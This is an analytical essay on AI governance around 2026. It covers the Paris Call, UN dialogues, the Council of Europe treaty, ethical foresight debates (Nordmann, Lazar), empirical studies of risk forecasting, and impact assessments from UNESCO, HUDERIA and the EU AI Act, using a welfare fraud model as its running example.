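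On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

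Governments brought different priorities to the UN's Dialogue. The American delegation came at working level and talked about adoption and economic growth, while the European Union's warned against a race to the bottom, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Supporters of the United Nations see growing international convergence around human rights, which Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, say is reflected in the Dialogue and the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly did set up the Dialogue by consensus, and governments that had no say in earlier texts now have a seat, but attending a meeting requires little of a government.

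Governments came closest to agreeing on rules to protect children. Tanner and colleagues report that G7 leaders committed at their June meeting in France to age-appropriate AI systems and coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a child safety pledge three weeks later, and the co-chairs singled out children in their summary. This near-agreement resembles the agreement about reproductive cloning.

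### The treaty and the UNESCO text

A binding treaty is a better test than a declaration, because a government that ratifies one accepts legal duties. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only such treaty open to countries around the world. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI by public authorities, such as welfare agencies, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people ways to challenge decisions that harm their rights. Each government can choose whether to apply these duties to private companies or address the risks in some other way. The treaty does not cover national security.

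The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. Golpayegani and colleagues found no ratifications by March 2026, but ratification is often slow for procedural reasons, such as crowded parliamentary timetables, so the delay alone does not prove reluctance. Parties that ratify would still each decide how people could challenge an AI system's flagging them for fraud, whether in a court that can suspend the system or through a complaints form.

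The UNESCO Recommendation will lose the formal support of its most powerful backer when the United States leaves UNESCO at the end of December 2026. The United States had rejoined in 2023 but announced in July 2025 that it would leave again. The State Department complained of a "globalist, ideological agenda" and of UNESCO's admission of Palestine, and did not mention AI. The departure is therefore weak evidence of whether American officials reject the Recommendation's principles, but it removes one forum in which other governments could ask them to apply those principles.

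### Values, rivalry, capacity and interests

A government may decline to adopt a rule because it disagrees with the rule, because a rival proposed it, because it lacks the staff to enforce it, or because adopting it would cost money. These reasons can look identical from outside, but they have different implications for convergence. Training and equipment can fix a lack of capacity within a few years, but they are unlikely to change anyone's moral views.

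The evidence is most direct for differences in capacity, because governments put capacity first in their own submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. A benefits agency in a country with few specialists may have to buy a fraud model from abroad and accept the supplier's word that it is fair. If it then launches a model that a German agency would reject, the two agencies may hold the same view of fairness and differ only in what they could check.

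Governments' interests explain much of which AI groups and treaties they joined. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation within about a month. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's treaty in 2024 and the Chinese agreement in 2026. These combinations make sense for governments that want chips, training and good relations with everybody, but would be odd if membership expressed a country's moral outlook. The Shanghai organisation's members, which include Brazil, Iran, Vietnam and Serbia, also have little in common culturally or politically, so they probably did not join because they share a distinctive ethics of AI.

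Rivalry matters most for binding rules. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN process cannot impose constraints on the United States or China. Both countries also stayed out of the Paris Call. Rivalry is a simpler explanation for this than moral belief, because it is hard to think of a moral belief about AI that the two governments share with each other but not with France or Canada. Each has leading AI companies and may be wary of commitments that might slow them down while the other's continue, although neither absence proves this.

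Some of the disagreement appears to be about values. The American-led statement treats enterprise as a value in its own right, whereas the Shanghai agreement emphasises sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations. A government that sincerely believes in either will sometimes oppose a rule that others support. But the same words serve those governments' interests, since American companies want fewer restrictions and Chinese officials do not want foreigners to judge how they use surveillance. Readers cannot tell from the texts whether values or interests are the stronger motive.

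Policy changes within one country give a little evidence against the idea that each civilisation has its own settled view of AI. The United States signed the Council of Europe's treaty in September 2024, under President Biden, and was leading a coalition for lighter regulation less than two years later, under President Trump. American culture cannot have changed that much in so short a time. Either the two administrations hold different values, which would mean that some important moral disagreements exist within countries as well as between them, or they weighed the country's interests differently.

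The evidence from 2026 clearly shows unequal capacity and divided interests, and the two largest powers' refusals to sign agreements show rivalry. Evidence of disagreement over values is stronger for individuals than for governments, and even individuals differ in how much weight they give to principles that nearly everyone accepts to some degree. This is less division than many sceptics assume, but it gives optimists little support, because a government that rejects a rule for selfish reasons has still rejected it.

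### What would count as convergence

To find out whether rules are converging, researchers would have to compare what governments require of the same kind of system at two dates. Another declaration with 91 signatures would add almost nothing to what is already known. A researcher could check, for instance, whether a country obliges an agency to test a fraud model for unequal error rates, publish the results and let claimants appeal, and then check again five years later. Requirements that had grown more alike would count as convergence. If more governments endorsed fairness while their requirements stayed as varied as before, the result would be Faveri and Bhasin's divergence within convergence.

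An early test may come in 2027. At the Geneva meeting, Costa Rica suggested a "minimum viable interoperability" by that year, which Chatham House describes as shared terminology, comparable classes of risk, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways of evaluating systems in several languages. The classes of risk would reveal the most, because governments would have to say where particular systems belong. If most governments put welfare fraud scoring in the highest permitted class, they would agree on a rule, or at least on when strict rules apply. If they adopted shared classes but placed the system in different ones, they would again agree only in words. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports Guterres's call in November for a global framework within a year, which could be judged the same way.

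Testing whether decisions are converging requires a different method, in which review boards in several countries receive the same file on the same system. For example, 20 boards in each of two countries could examine the welfare agency's fraud model, and different boards could repeat the exercise five years later.

| | Boards that approve, country A | Boards that approve, country B | Chance that one board from each country agrees |
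|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 38% |
| Five years later | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 50% |

Although the gap between the countries has shrunk from 50 points to 10, a board from A and a board from B now agree only half the time, no more often than by chance, because the boards within each country have become more divided. Decisions would be converging only if the last column rose well above 50 per cent and stayed there on hard cases as well as obvious abuses.

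The same experiment could separate some of the causes. Giving every board the same audit results, the same expert help and enough time would remove most differences in capacity. Because the system and the company would be invented, no board would have a national industry to protect or a rival to resist. Any remaining disagreement between countries would then be better evidence of different values than anything governments signed in 2026, especially if the boards explained their reasons. If the disagreement largely vanished, the case that the principles are already shared would be much stronger, and the remaining obstacles would be money, staff and politics.

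## Whether ethical risks can be foreseen

A review board that examines a fraud-detection model before launch has to rely on predictions of how the model will affect claimants. Advocates of ethical foresight think people can make these predictions well enough and early enough to change the design. Critics say the predictions are mostly wrong, and that making them diverts attention from people whom existing systems already harm.

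### The case against looking ahead

In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology for treating possibilities as facts. Their arguments began with an "if", some remarkable thing the technology might one day do, and moved to a "then", a consequence that society had to deal with at once. Officials at a welfare agency can make the same mistake. If the agency buys a fraud model, caseworkers may stop questioning its scores, and if they stop, the finance ministry may cut the budget for appeals. After hearing this story a few times, the officials might start planning as though appeals will disappear. But if the agency has a 50 per cent chance of buying the model, and the two later steps have chances of 50 and 40 per cent given the step before, the chance that all three happen is only 10 per cent.

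Nordmann also regarded ethical attention as scarce. When officials spend an afternoon on the imagined loss of appeals, they have less time for claimants who have already waited months for an appeal.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, made a related criticism in 2021 when he argued that many critics accept a company's claims about its product and merely turn the promise into a threat. He called this "criti-hype". For example, a vendor might say that its model can spot dishonest claimants from their bank records, and a critic might warn of a state that knows everybody's secrets, without either asking whether the model works.

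Technological determinism, the idea that a technology's properties determine what society will do with it, makes such mistakes easier. Seth Lazar, who defends looking ahead, concedes that ethicists and other commentators have often reasoned this way. Some predicted that personalised feeds would trap everyone in political bubbles, and others that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. Some also warned that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets, but research has found that its effects are modest at most.

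A few selected failures do not show how often forecasts fail. The more serious complaint is that hardly anyone has measured how accurate the methods are. *What is anticipatory ethics about?*, an unsigned blog post, observes that neither Brey nor later reviewers evaluated how well any forecasting method performs. It adds that ethicists concerned with unknown side effects must forecast both the side effect and its moral consequences, so their errors multiply. The post also asserts that the methods do no better than chance, but it does not test this claim. It is also unclear what chance would mean here, because a team listing possible harms is not choosing between outcomes with known odds.

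### Lazar's defence

In 2025, Lazar argued that ethicists should limit their foresight to what Lazar calls the technological horizon, meaning the futures that people can reasonably understand from present AI and present institutions. Someone who imagines a new society as well as a new technology has too many unknowns to reason about, and nobody can redesign a purely hypothetical system.

Ethicists can look for discrete hazards and opportunities within the horizon, as Lazar recommends. The main example is AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision. Large platform companies already dominate the economy in which people will use these agents, so agents are likely to concentrate power further. Other pressures may outweigh this tendency, and people can act on it now. The approach avoids determinism because it treats harm as something a system and its surroundings produce together.

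Lazar thinks that anticipation is especially worthwhile when four conditions hold:

1. The technology is advancing rapidly.
2. Little time may pass between a research discovery and its use across society.
3. The best and worst possible outcomes are far apart.
4. People have ways to influence the outcome beforehand.

Lazar acknowledges that the second condition is contentious. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that research usually takes a long time to become useful products, which would leave time to wait and see. Lazar replies that AI companies can send a new model to billions of people through a software update. Both can be right, because a chatbot company can update its model overnight, while a benefits agency may need years to buy a scoring system. The agency therefore has less reason to hurry, but it easily meets the fourth condition because its own staff write the requirements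 for the supplier.

Lazar's reply to the charge of hype is less convincing. Lazar says that a conditional projection cannot plausibly contribute to hype, but Nordmann's complaint was that readers forget the condition. Stating a rough probability for each condition would help more than the word "if" does. Lazar's reply to the charge of neglecting present harms is stronger, because critics have mostly assumed that work on future risks draws attention away from present ones, which is an empirical question.

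How far ahead ethical risks can be foreseen is also disputed. Lazar suspects that foresight can extend to transformative AI, meaning systems that rapidly change nearly every part of society, because such systems will probably resemble today's in design and arrive in a world much like today's. If either assumption is wrong, Lazar accepts that ethical work on these systems is neither feasible nor urgent. This limit hardly affects foresight about a welfare fraud model, which uses familiar methods in a familiar institution.

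### Whether warnings limited algorithmic discrimination

Lazar's main evidence that anticipation works is the history of algorithmic discrimination. People now widely accept that careless machine learning can discriminate, but Lazar thinks the harm has been smaller than a reader of the research might have feared. In Lazar's view, researchers limited the harm by exposing biases early, proposing remedies and arguing against using systems that nobody could fix.

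This is a success of foresight only if the warnings came first and made the harm smaller than it would otherwise have been. Lazar does not measure the harm. Slow adoption, existing discrimination law or exaggerated fears could also explain a low total. So could poor records, because a claimant whom a model wrongly flags rarely learns why.

Warnings have not always come before a system was in use. COMPAS was already scoring defendants when ProPublica examined it in 2016. Lazar allows for such cases by saying that researchers intervened beforehand "or at least early". The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud despite years of published warnings, although its risk model predated most of that research.

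There is better evidence that exposure changes behaviour. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent audit after which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates. An audit of a product already on sale detects a harm rather than foreseeing it, but a developer who reads the audit can check the next product for the same harm before launch. Lazar's claim is therefore plausible for companies that auditors named and their close competitors, but unproven for the field as a whole.

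### Why a successful warning looks wrong

Suppose a team warns the welfare agency that honest claimants will miss their rent, so the agency continues their payments and no one misses the rent. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) point out in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* that the forecast is then wrong in a narrow sense, but the process succeeded.

The distortion can be large. Suppose a team gives 100 agencies one warning each. Sixty warnings are sound, meaning the harm will happen unless the agency acts, and 40 are false alarms. Action always prevents the harm.

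| Which warnings agencies act on | Harms that still occur | Share of all warnings that come true | Share of ignored warnings that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| 50, chosen at random | 30 | 30% | 60% |
| 50, all of them sound | 10 | 10% | 20% |

The team is equally good in every row, but it looks worse the better the agencies are at recognising a sound warning. Counting only the ignored warnings would solve the problem if agencies chose at random which warnings to act on, but they don't. The same ambiguity can also make a bad team look good. If an agency acts on a false alarm and nothing happens, the team can take credit for preventing a harm that would not have happened anyway.

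Katzman and colleagues conclude that evaluators should instead judge the process of anticipation, which the paper divides into planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. An evaluator would ask whom the team consulted, what it wrote down, whether it acted on what it found and how it prepared for harms it could not prevent. If an AI tool later hurt someone, regulators could hold its developers liable for skipping a step or doing it badly.

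This gives regulators something they can inspect, but they still need evidence about outcomes. A hospital inspector can reasonably check whether surgeons wash their hands because researchers have shown that hand-washing prevents infections. Nobody has yet shown that consulting more people or drawing more scenarios prevents AI harms. Katzman and colleagues treat the standards for a good process as an open question.

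Accuracy matters because acting on warnings costs money. If acting on each warning costs an agency 10,000 euros and prevents 200,000 euros' worth of harm when the warning is sound, the spending is worthwhile when more than one warning in 20 is sound. At one in ten, the agency would prevent twice as much harm as it spent, but at one in 50 it would lose most of the money. It needs some record of results to know how often a method's warnings are sound.

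### Old forecasts that someone could check

ETICA, the European project that searched the literature, finished in 2011, so the 10 to 15 years it covered are now over. People have since argued about the issues it listed for AI, such as privacy, but privacy is so broad a topic that it was almost certain to come up. The project's clearest error was omitting discrimination. Scoring ETICA fairly would mean counting such omissions and checking whether it made any claim about privacy that could have turned out false.

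Researchers have also made many small forecasts of their own. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, but it made the statement optional the following year. Drawing on earlier studies, Katzman and colleagues report that computer scientists may mention potential harms but rarely discuss or carry out ways to reduce them. They also report that computer scientists concentrate on harms from technical errors and overlook social effects on a wide range of people. These findings don't measure how often the forecasts were right. The 2020 statements are dated and public, so someone could compare the more specific ones with what happened to the technologies.

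### Experiments with teams and AI assistants

Recent experiments have tested whether AI can help people think of more risks, or better ones. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 participants. Six teams considered a companionship chatbot, and four considered a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half the teams could ask an AI tool for hints, related incidents or help with grouping their ideas. Five people with legal or AI engineering jobs then rated each idea, without knowing what would actually happen.

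| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility of risks (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Judged probability of risks (1 to 7) | 4.83 | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Judged severity of risks (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Participants' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.03 | 1.77 | 2.00 |
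| Participants' anxiety (1 to 5) | 1.77 | 2.47 | 2.71 | 2.81 |

The differences in ratings were all statistically significant for the chatbot, but none of those in the table were for the kidney system. This suggests that the tool helped less where the subject needed specialist knowledge. However, only one team worked on each combination of method, subject and AI help, so a talented or quiet team could account for part of any difference.

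The experiment measured how many ideas the teams produced, how raters judged their quality and how the participants felt. There is some reason to doubt the feelings, because teams with AI help became more confident, less anxious and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend, although nobody had shown that their assessments were more accurate. One participant admitted that the team grew less critical of the tool when time was short.

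*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) went further by using AI agents to imagine the risks. The agents used the Futures Wheel, a method that starts with a technology in the middle of a page and maps its possible consequences, then what could follow from each of those, for three rounds. The four subjects were a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" for bereaved people, and a purely conceptual app for ordering one's own death. After 30 runs for each subject, the researchers filtered the results down to 103 systemic risks, meaning risks with wide and cascading effects on society.

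For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the same exercise, some with AI suggestions and some without. Another 170 experts then rated the agents' risks, and 120 rated 89 risks that people had identified. The agents identified a wider range of risks. Only 24 per cent of the risks in the least systemic human set counted as systemic. But the raters thought the experts' risks were more likely to happen.

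Nordmann's objection would lead one to expect that pattern. The Futures Wheel is a chain of "ifs", and even if each link has a 70 per cent chance, a third-round consequence has only about a 34 per cent chance. More remote consequences are usually more systemic and less likely. The study therefore shows that agents can add breadth, and that people who judge the results should keep track of the links. The breadth is also limited, since seven senior specialists who reviewed 85 of the risks the agents identified thought of 19 more.

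Govers and colleagues noticed the opposite. People raised more systemic risks, and the AI's risks mostly concerned the model's capabilities. One of the two tools followed a procedure that works outwards in rounds, while the other gave short hints to a team that wanted risks a developer could fix. So what an AI system contributes to foresight seems to depend a good deal on its instructions.

### Tests built on harms already known

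Two other studies examine where known harms might arise next. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, wrote 40 short scenarios about disease diagnosis and hiring. Each described one of five kinds of bias from the point of view of one of four parties, such as a patient or a developer. The biases included training data that leave out part of the population and using a system for a purpose it was not built for. The 251 participants, students at two European universities, each read two scenarios and chose up to two likely harms from a list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions.

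The result is a table for each field that links kinds of bias to the harms people expect from them, and it measures agreement among assessors. A harm normally enters the table if at least half of them chose it. Where no harm reached half, the most popular one went in, so a filled cell does not always mean agreement. All the students had attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm before answering, which probably made their answers more alike. They also could only choose harms from a list, and the researchers had left out harms to society as a whole because these are hard to trace to a particular design decision. For the fraud system, such a table could remind developers that unrepresentative data may cause someone to lose a benefit, but they could not learn from it that people had stopped taking in relatives.

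*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that searches 2,034 past AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product, comparing features such as the type of technology, the field of use and the users. Judges preferred its suggestions to those of a simpler search by similarity of wording in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2 per cent. They preferred its suggestions almost as often, in 128 of 150 comparisons, for products released after the tool's training data ended.

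The researchers did not check whether any of the later products in the second result went on to cause harm, so that result does not establish a successful forecast. The comparisons measure relevance as judged by GPT-4o, an AI model that had also supplied the relevance scores used in training. It agreed with human judgement on 43 of 50 pairs. In a separate part of the study, 21 people drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, used the tool and revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 scales, including rigour and completeness. These ratings are evidence that participants found the tool useful, but there was no control group, so they may partly reflect an extra hour of thought.

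### What panels of experts agree on

Delphi studies record explicit judgements about the future. The largest recent one, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts rated severity and likelihood only for those they knew about. They spread 100 points across five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses.

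On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no further measures. The figure for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5 per cent, or 12 per cent with practical, cost-effective measures. Even with such measures, all 24 risks stayed at 5 per cent or more.

Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do, and that people worried about AI may be more willing to answer such surveys. A risk's ranking also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts named their three greatest concerns, but twentieth when those who knew the subject rated its severity.

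The forecasts can be scored after September 2030, but the results may not show much about their accuracy. The averages imply that at least two of the 24 kinds of risk should turn catastrophic if nobody takes further measures, since eighteen chances of 10 per cent and six of 5 per cent add up to 2.1. Yet the risks overlap, and a single crisis could set off most of them together. In that case, the experts' figures would be compatible with a chance of nearly 80 per cent that no catastrophe happens. The absence of a catastrophe by September 2030 would therefore be only weak evidence against their forecasts. Questions about smaller and more frequent harms would test the experts much better.

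The study used a strict rule to measure agreement on who is vulnerable and who is responsible. At least 90 per cent of answers had to lie within one point of the median, and more than 60 per cent exactly on it. The experts agreed in 81 per cent of the cases where they thought a group was extremely vulnerable to a risk, but in only 14 per cent of those where they thought it was moderately vulnerable. They also disagreed widely about how likely catastrophes were. Where the experts agreed after reading one another's reasons, the cause may have been better information or a shared mistake.

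In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that aims to bring out disagreement. They invited 203 European specialists in mid-2024 and heard from 29, including only two or three from industry. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both, and the organisers did not show participants the first round's full results. The study is therefore closer to two linked surveys than to a panel whose members revise their views.

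Its most useful finding is a gap between what the experts wanted and what they expected. For example, they favoured more citizen participation in governing AI but thought it unlikely. They also broadly agreed that whether European rules stay useful will depend more on enforcement than on technical wording. These results describe the experts' opinions, though one survey item, that the European Union will set up new forms of participation such as citizen panels, is specific enough to check later. That item concerns institutions and does not forecast harm.

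### Warnings compared with later events

Allmendinger and colleagues come closest to checking warnings against outcomes. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about their material risks, including those from AI. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 company filings, and found 1,901 incidents for which the company had filed reports both before and after. For each of these, they sorted risks into 24 types and checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand.

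In 44.8 per cent of cases, the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. In half, it disclosed the risk neither before nor afterwards. Disclosures covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the flow of information or to democracy. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors of that kind of risk. Changes to Google's search engine that month cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, but Alphabet's filings contained no warning of that kind of risk.

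This measures what companies disclose, which may differ from what they foresee. Alphabet's staff, for example, may have foreseen the harm to news sites and judged that investors would not care. The measure also counts misses but not false alarms, so a company that listed all 24 types every year would score 100 per cent. Similarly, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, companies' warnings about cyberattacks used to be associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after regulators' guidance led companies to issue warnings regardless of their exposure.

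A good test also needs a record of harms that is independent of the warnings. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, built one from Reddit, using an AI model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026. The posts covered the risks on experts' lists and more specific ones that the lists overlook, such as distinct kinds of privacy violation. Others described grief after a company withdrew an AI companion. However, in a check of 100 posts, about three in ten of those the model had selected did not concern AI harm. Some posts describe fears rather than events, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, so many welfare claimants would not appear in the record.

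### What a proper test would need

The experiments and Delphi studies show that structured methods and AI tools can produce more ideas, and ideas that raters find more plausible, but none of them measured whether warnings came true. The advocates' claim that foresight works and the sceptics' claim that it fails are equally untested.

A test with welfare agencies would begin with warnings specific enough for events to prove them wrong. A team could write, "If the agency suspends payments as planned, at least 5 per cent of honest claimants whom the model flags will miss a rent payment within a year." A warning such as "The model threatens claimants' welfare" would be too vague. The team would also state a probability, and the researchers would seal the warning before launch.

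Other teams would spend the same time on the same system without the foresight method. The test should also include a simple list of the most common harms from past incidents, because an elaborate exercise that predicts harms no better than the list is not worth the effort. People who had not seen any of the warnings would then record the harms that occurred, including those that no team had foreseen. The scoring should penalize both missed harms and false alarms, so that teams gain no advantage by warning of very little or of everything.

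Researchers need a fairly large number of cases. If ordinary discussion identifies 35 per cent of later harms and the method identifies 50 per cent, they need about 170 harms in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At five harms per system, that means at least 34 systems in each group, whereas Govers and colleagues had ten workshops and two systems. In practice, researchers would need more than 34 because harms from the same system are not independent.

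Warnings are hardest to test when an agency acts on them and prevents the harm, but researchers cannot ask an agency to ignore a credible warning that people will lose their homes. They could compare agencies that launch at different times, or record each agency's design changes and score only the warnings that those changes did not affect. They could also give teams the original plans for an old system whose results are already known. This last option suits people who have never heard of the system, but it works poorly for AI agents because their training data may include reports of what went wrong.

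Even a perfect record would settle only the factual part of an ethical warning. Anyone can check whether honest people of one nationality faced twice the risk of investigation. Whether that made the system unfair depends on which definition of fairness the assessors accept, and they would have to choose it before the results came in. Moral standards may also shift in the meantime, as in the scenario in which claimants stop regarding their bank statements as private, so teams could correctly predict what a system would do but misjudge how people would see it.

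A modest version of the test may already be possible. Govers and colleagues' teams listed the risks of companion chatbots in June and July 2025, and Rowe and colleagues' posts continue for almost a year after that. Someone could check which of the listed risks appear in the later posts, and which harms in those posts no team had listed. Because companion chatbots were already on sale in 2025, the comparison would partly test what the teams knew about the present. A low score would still be informative, because a team that misses existing harms is unlikely to do better with a product that nobody has built.

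## Whether official impact assessments put principles into practice

Public bodies are adopting ethical impact assessments before anyone has proved that ethical risks can be foreseen reliably. These assessments are documented procedures for judging a particular system against stated principles, usually before launch. International organisations, lawmakers and engineers have each written their own versions, which contain many of the same questions. They include less about who checks the answers and very little about which answers should stop a launch.

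| Procedure | Who assesses | Who checks | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's ethical impact assessment | officials buying the system, with its supplier | no outside body, though governments may publish the result | changes to the design or contract; the Recommendation rules out a few uses |
| UNESCO's readiness assessment | UNESCO and the country's government | no separate body | recommendations to the government |
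| HUDERIA (Council of Europe) | any public body or company that chooses to | nobody, unless national law says otherwise | a mitigation plan, or a decision not to proceed |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | the organisation using the system | a national authority receives the results | planned measures against harm, but no automatic ban |
| IEEE 7000 | the organisation designing the system | an outside assessor, if the organisation hires one | new design requirements |

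### UNESCO's questions for buyers

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for officials who buy AI systems, because many algorithms reach public services that way. The officials begin by describing the system and explaining why they prefer it to a method without AI. They name the person with final authority over the project and plan how to consult the people it will affect. They must also say whether anyone could use the system for social scoring or mass surveillance, which UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation rules out.

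They then work through seven sections based on the Recommendation's principles, each with questions about safeguards and tables of good and bad effects. The fraud team might write in one table that honest claimants will miss their rent when payments stop. The team would grade that harm on a scale from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic", record who suffers it and for how long, and estimate how likely it is and how easily the agency could put it right. UNESCO also asks in which extreme cases the agency would switch the system off at once. This is one of its most useful questions because the agency has to set a limit before it has spent much money on the system.

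An agency that buys a finished product rarely knows how the supplier trained it. UNESCO therefore suggests sending some of the assessment's questions to bidders and using their answers to help choose a supplier. A company that refuses to disclose its error rates could lose the contract, a more immediate penalty than most ethics documents provide for. But no outside body has to approve the completed assessment, and UNESCO encourages governments to publish it but does not require them to.

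### UNESCO's assessments of countries

UNESCO and national governments use a second tool, UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology*, to assess together whether a country's laws, policies and institutions can cope with AI. India launched its report at the February 2026 summit. UNESCO prepared it with the government's IndiaAI Mission and a law firm, and consulted more than 600 stakeholders, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). A government that helps write its own assessment can supply facts that outsiders would struggle to get, but it has a reason to soften the conclusions.

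The number of countries that have completed their assessments is unclear. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) quotes UNESCO as saying it has "worked with nearly 60 countries", mostly in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, to run diagnostics and draft action plans. Since that figure includes work in progress, it is an upper limit on the number of assessments completed at the time. ITU describes efforts to implement the Recommendation as still in the early stages.

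Chile is the clearest case of policy changing after an assessment. It was among the first countries to complete one, and in May 2024 the government updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. UNESCO presents both as following its recommendations. But Chile had adopted an AI policy in 2021, before the assessment existed, and its bill sorts systems by risk much as the EU's AI Act does, so UNESCO was at most one influence. In El Salvador, the government's AI agency worked with UNESCO on a report, which Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* links to the country's plans for ethical AI. Governments that volunteer for an assessment were probably already planning to act on AI, so a fair test would compare them with similar governments that had not yet had one.

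### HUDERIA and the order of harms

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of its member states' representatives adopted the method in November 2024, and the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adds lists of risk factors to help people apply it. It has four elements:

1. The team studies the system's context, maps the harms it might cause and decides how much further assessment it needs.
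2. The team consults people whom the system may affect, if it thinks this appropriate.
3. It examines each harm in detail, looking at how serious it is, how many people it would affect and for how long, whether anyone could reverse it, and how probable it is.
4. It writes a plan that tries first to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position and, if all else fails, to compensate them.

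The team repeats the assessment as the system and its surroundings change. During the first element, it also answers what the Council of Europe calls "zero questions", such as whether an existing method would solve the problem better. If the risks outweigh the benefits, the team can abandon the system before the later work, but the people who make that decision may be the ones who want the system.

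Teams also choose how to combine their judgements of each harm. Suppose the fraud team rates two harms on a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (high).

| Harm | Seriousness | People affected | Difficulty of reversing | Probability | Marks multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants miss their rent | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Staff read private records they don't need | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |

HUDERIA permits a team to set priorities either by multiplying the marks, which puts the records first, or by always starting with the most serious harm, which puts the rent first. Two agencies could therefore agree on every mark in the table and still spend a limited budget on different problems.

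The Council of Europe defends this flexibility as a way to suit different countries and capacities and avoid burdening people who run low-risk systems. HUDERIA is not binding, even on countries that ratify the Council's AI treaty. These countries can use another method to meet the treaty's requirements.

The practical value of the Council of Europe's HUDERIA methodology is still hard to judge. A training academy and an online platform opened in June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment* (2025). But when the Council of Europe printed the April 2026 edition, it had not finished several supporting tools, including the detailed questions for deciding whom to consult.

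### The European Union's legal duty

The assessment in Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these procedures that is itself a legal obligation. It applies to most of the uses that the Act calls high-risk, and falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure is exempt. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, on a European Commission website, lists what the organisation must describe before it first uses the system:

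- how the system fits into its own work
- how long and how often it will use the system
- which kinds of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how staff will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The welfare agency would almost certainly have to carry out this assessment, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The Act exempts some tools that only prepare for a human decision, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A model that scores claimants for fraud from their personal records profiles them, so it would not be exempt even if a caseworker made the final decision.

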